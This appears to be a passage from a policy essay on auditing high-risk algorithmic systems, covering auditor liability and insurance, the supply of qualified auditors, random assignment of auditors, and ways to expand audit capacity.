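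Unlimited liability might drive small firms out of the market, because an auditor who charges €10,000 cannot risk a claim for €1 million without insurance. The remaining auditors could protect themselves by reporting "not established" whenever they had any doubt. A reasonable law would let applicants sue an auditor who negligently departed from the protocol, cap the damages and require auditors to carry enough insurance to pay them. An auditor who followed the protocol correctly would not be liable for a fault that the protocol itself missed. That rule would give auditors a strong reason to want a precise protocol.

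### The supply of auditors

Strict requirements for auditors only help if enough people can meet them. CERT-In's panel has 231 firms, but they are cybersecurity auditors. All the published New York bias audits that researchers could find by November 2024 came from only 11 firms.

If a country has 5,000 high-risk systems and each needs 150 hours of audit work a year, it needs roughly 500 auditors who each work 1,500 hours a year. Re-checking one system in five at half the effort takes another 50. The UK's assurance companies employ many more people than that, but most of them do not carry out independent audits and may lack the right combination of skills.

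A shortage of auditors also weakens random assignment. If only four firms can audit a type of system, and two of them have advised its seller, the regulator can assign only the other two. Both will know they are hard to replace, so the threat of removal is weaker. Duflo and colleagues did not face this shortage, because more auditors volunteered for the new audit scheme than it needed. They attribute this partly to the better pay.

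Adequate fees would therefore help. Regulators can also limit demand for audits at first by starting with the largest employers and lenders, whose decisions affect the most people. Letting one audit of a product serve all its customers, with a smaller check of each employer's own settings and results, would reduce demand further. Universities could do the re-checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and train new auditors at the same time. An academic who re-checks a firm's work should not advise that firm or its clients.
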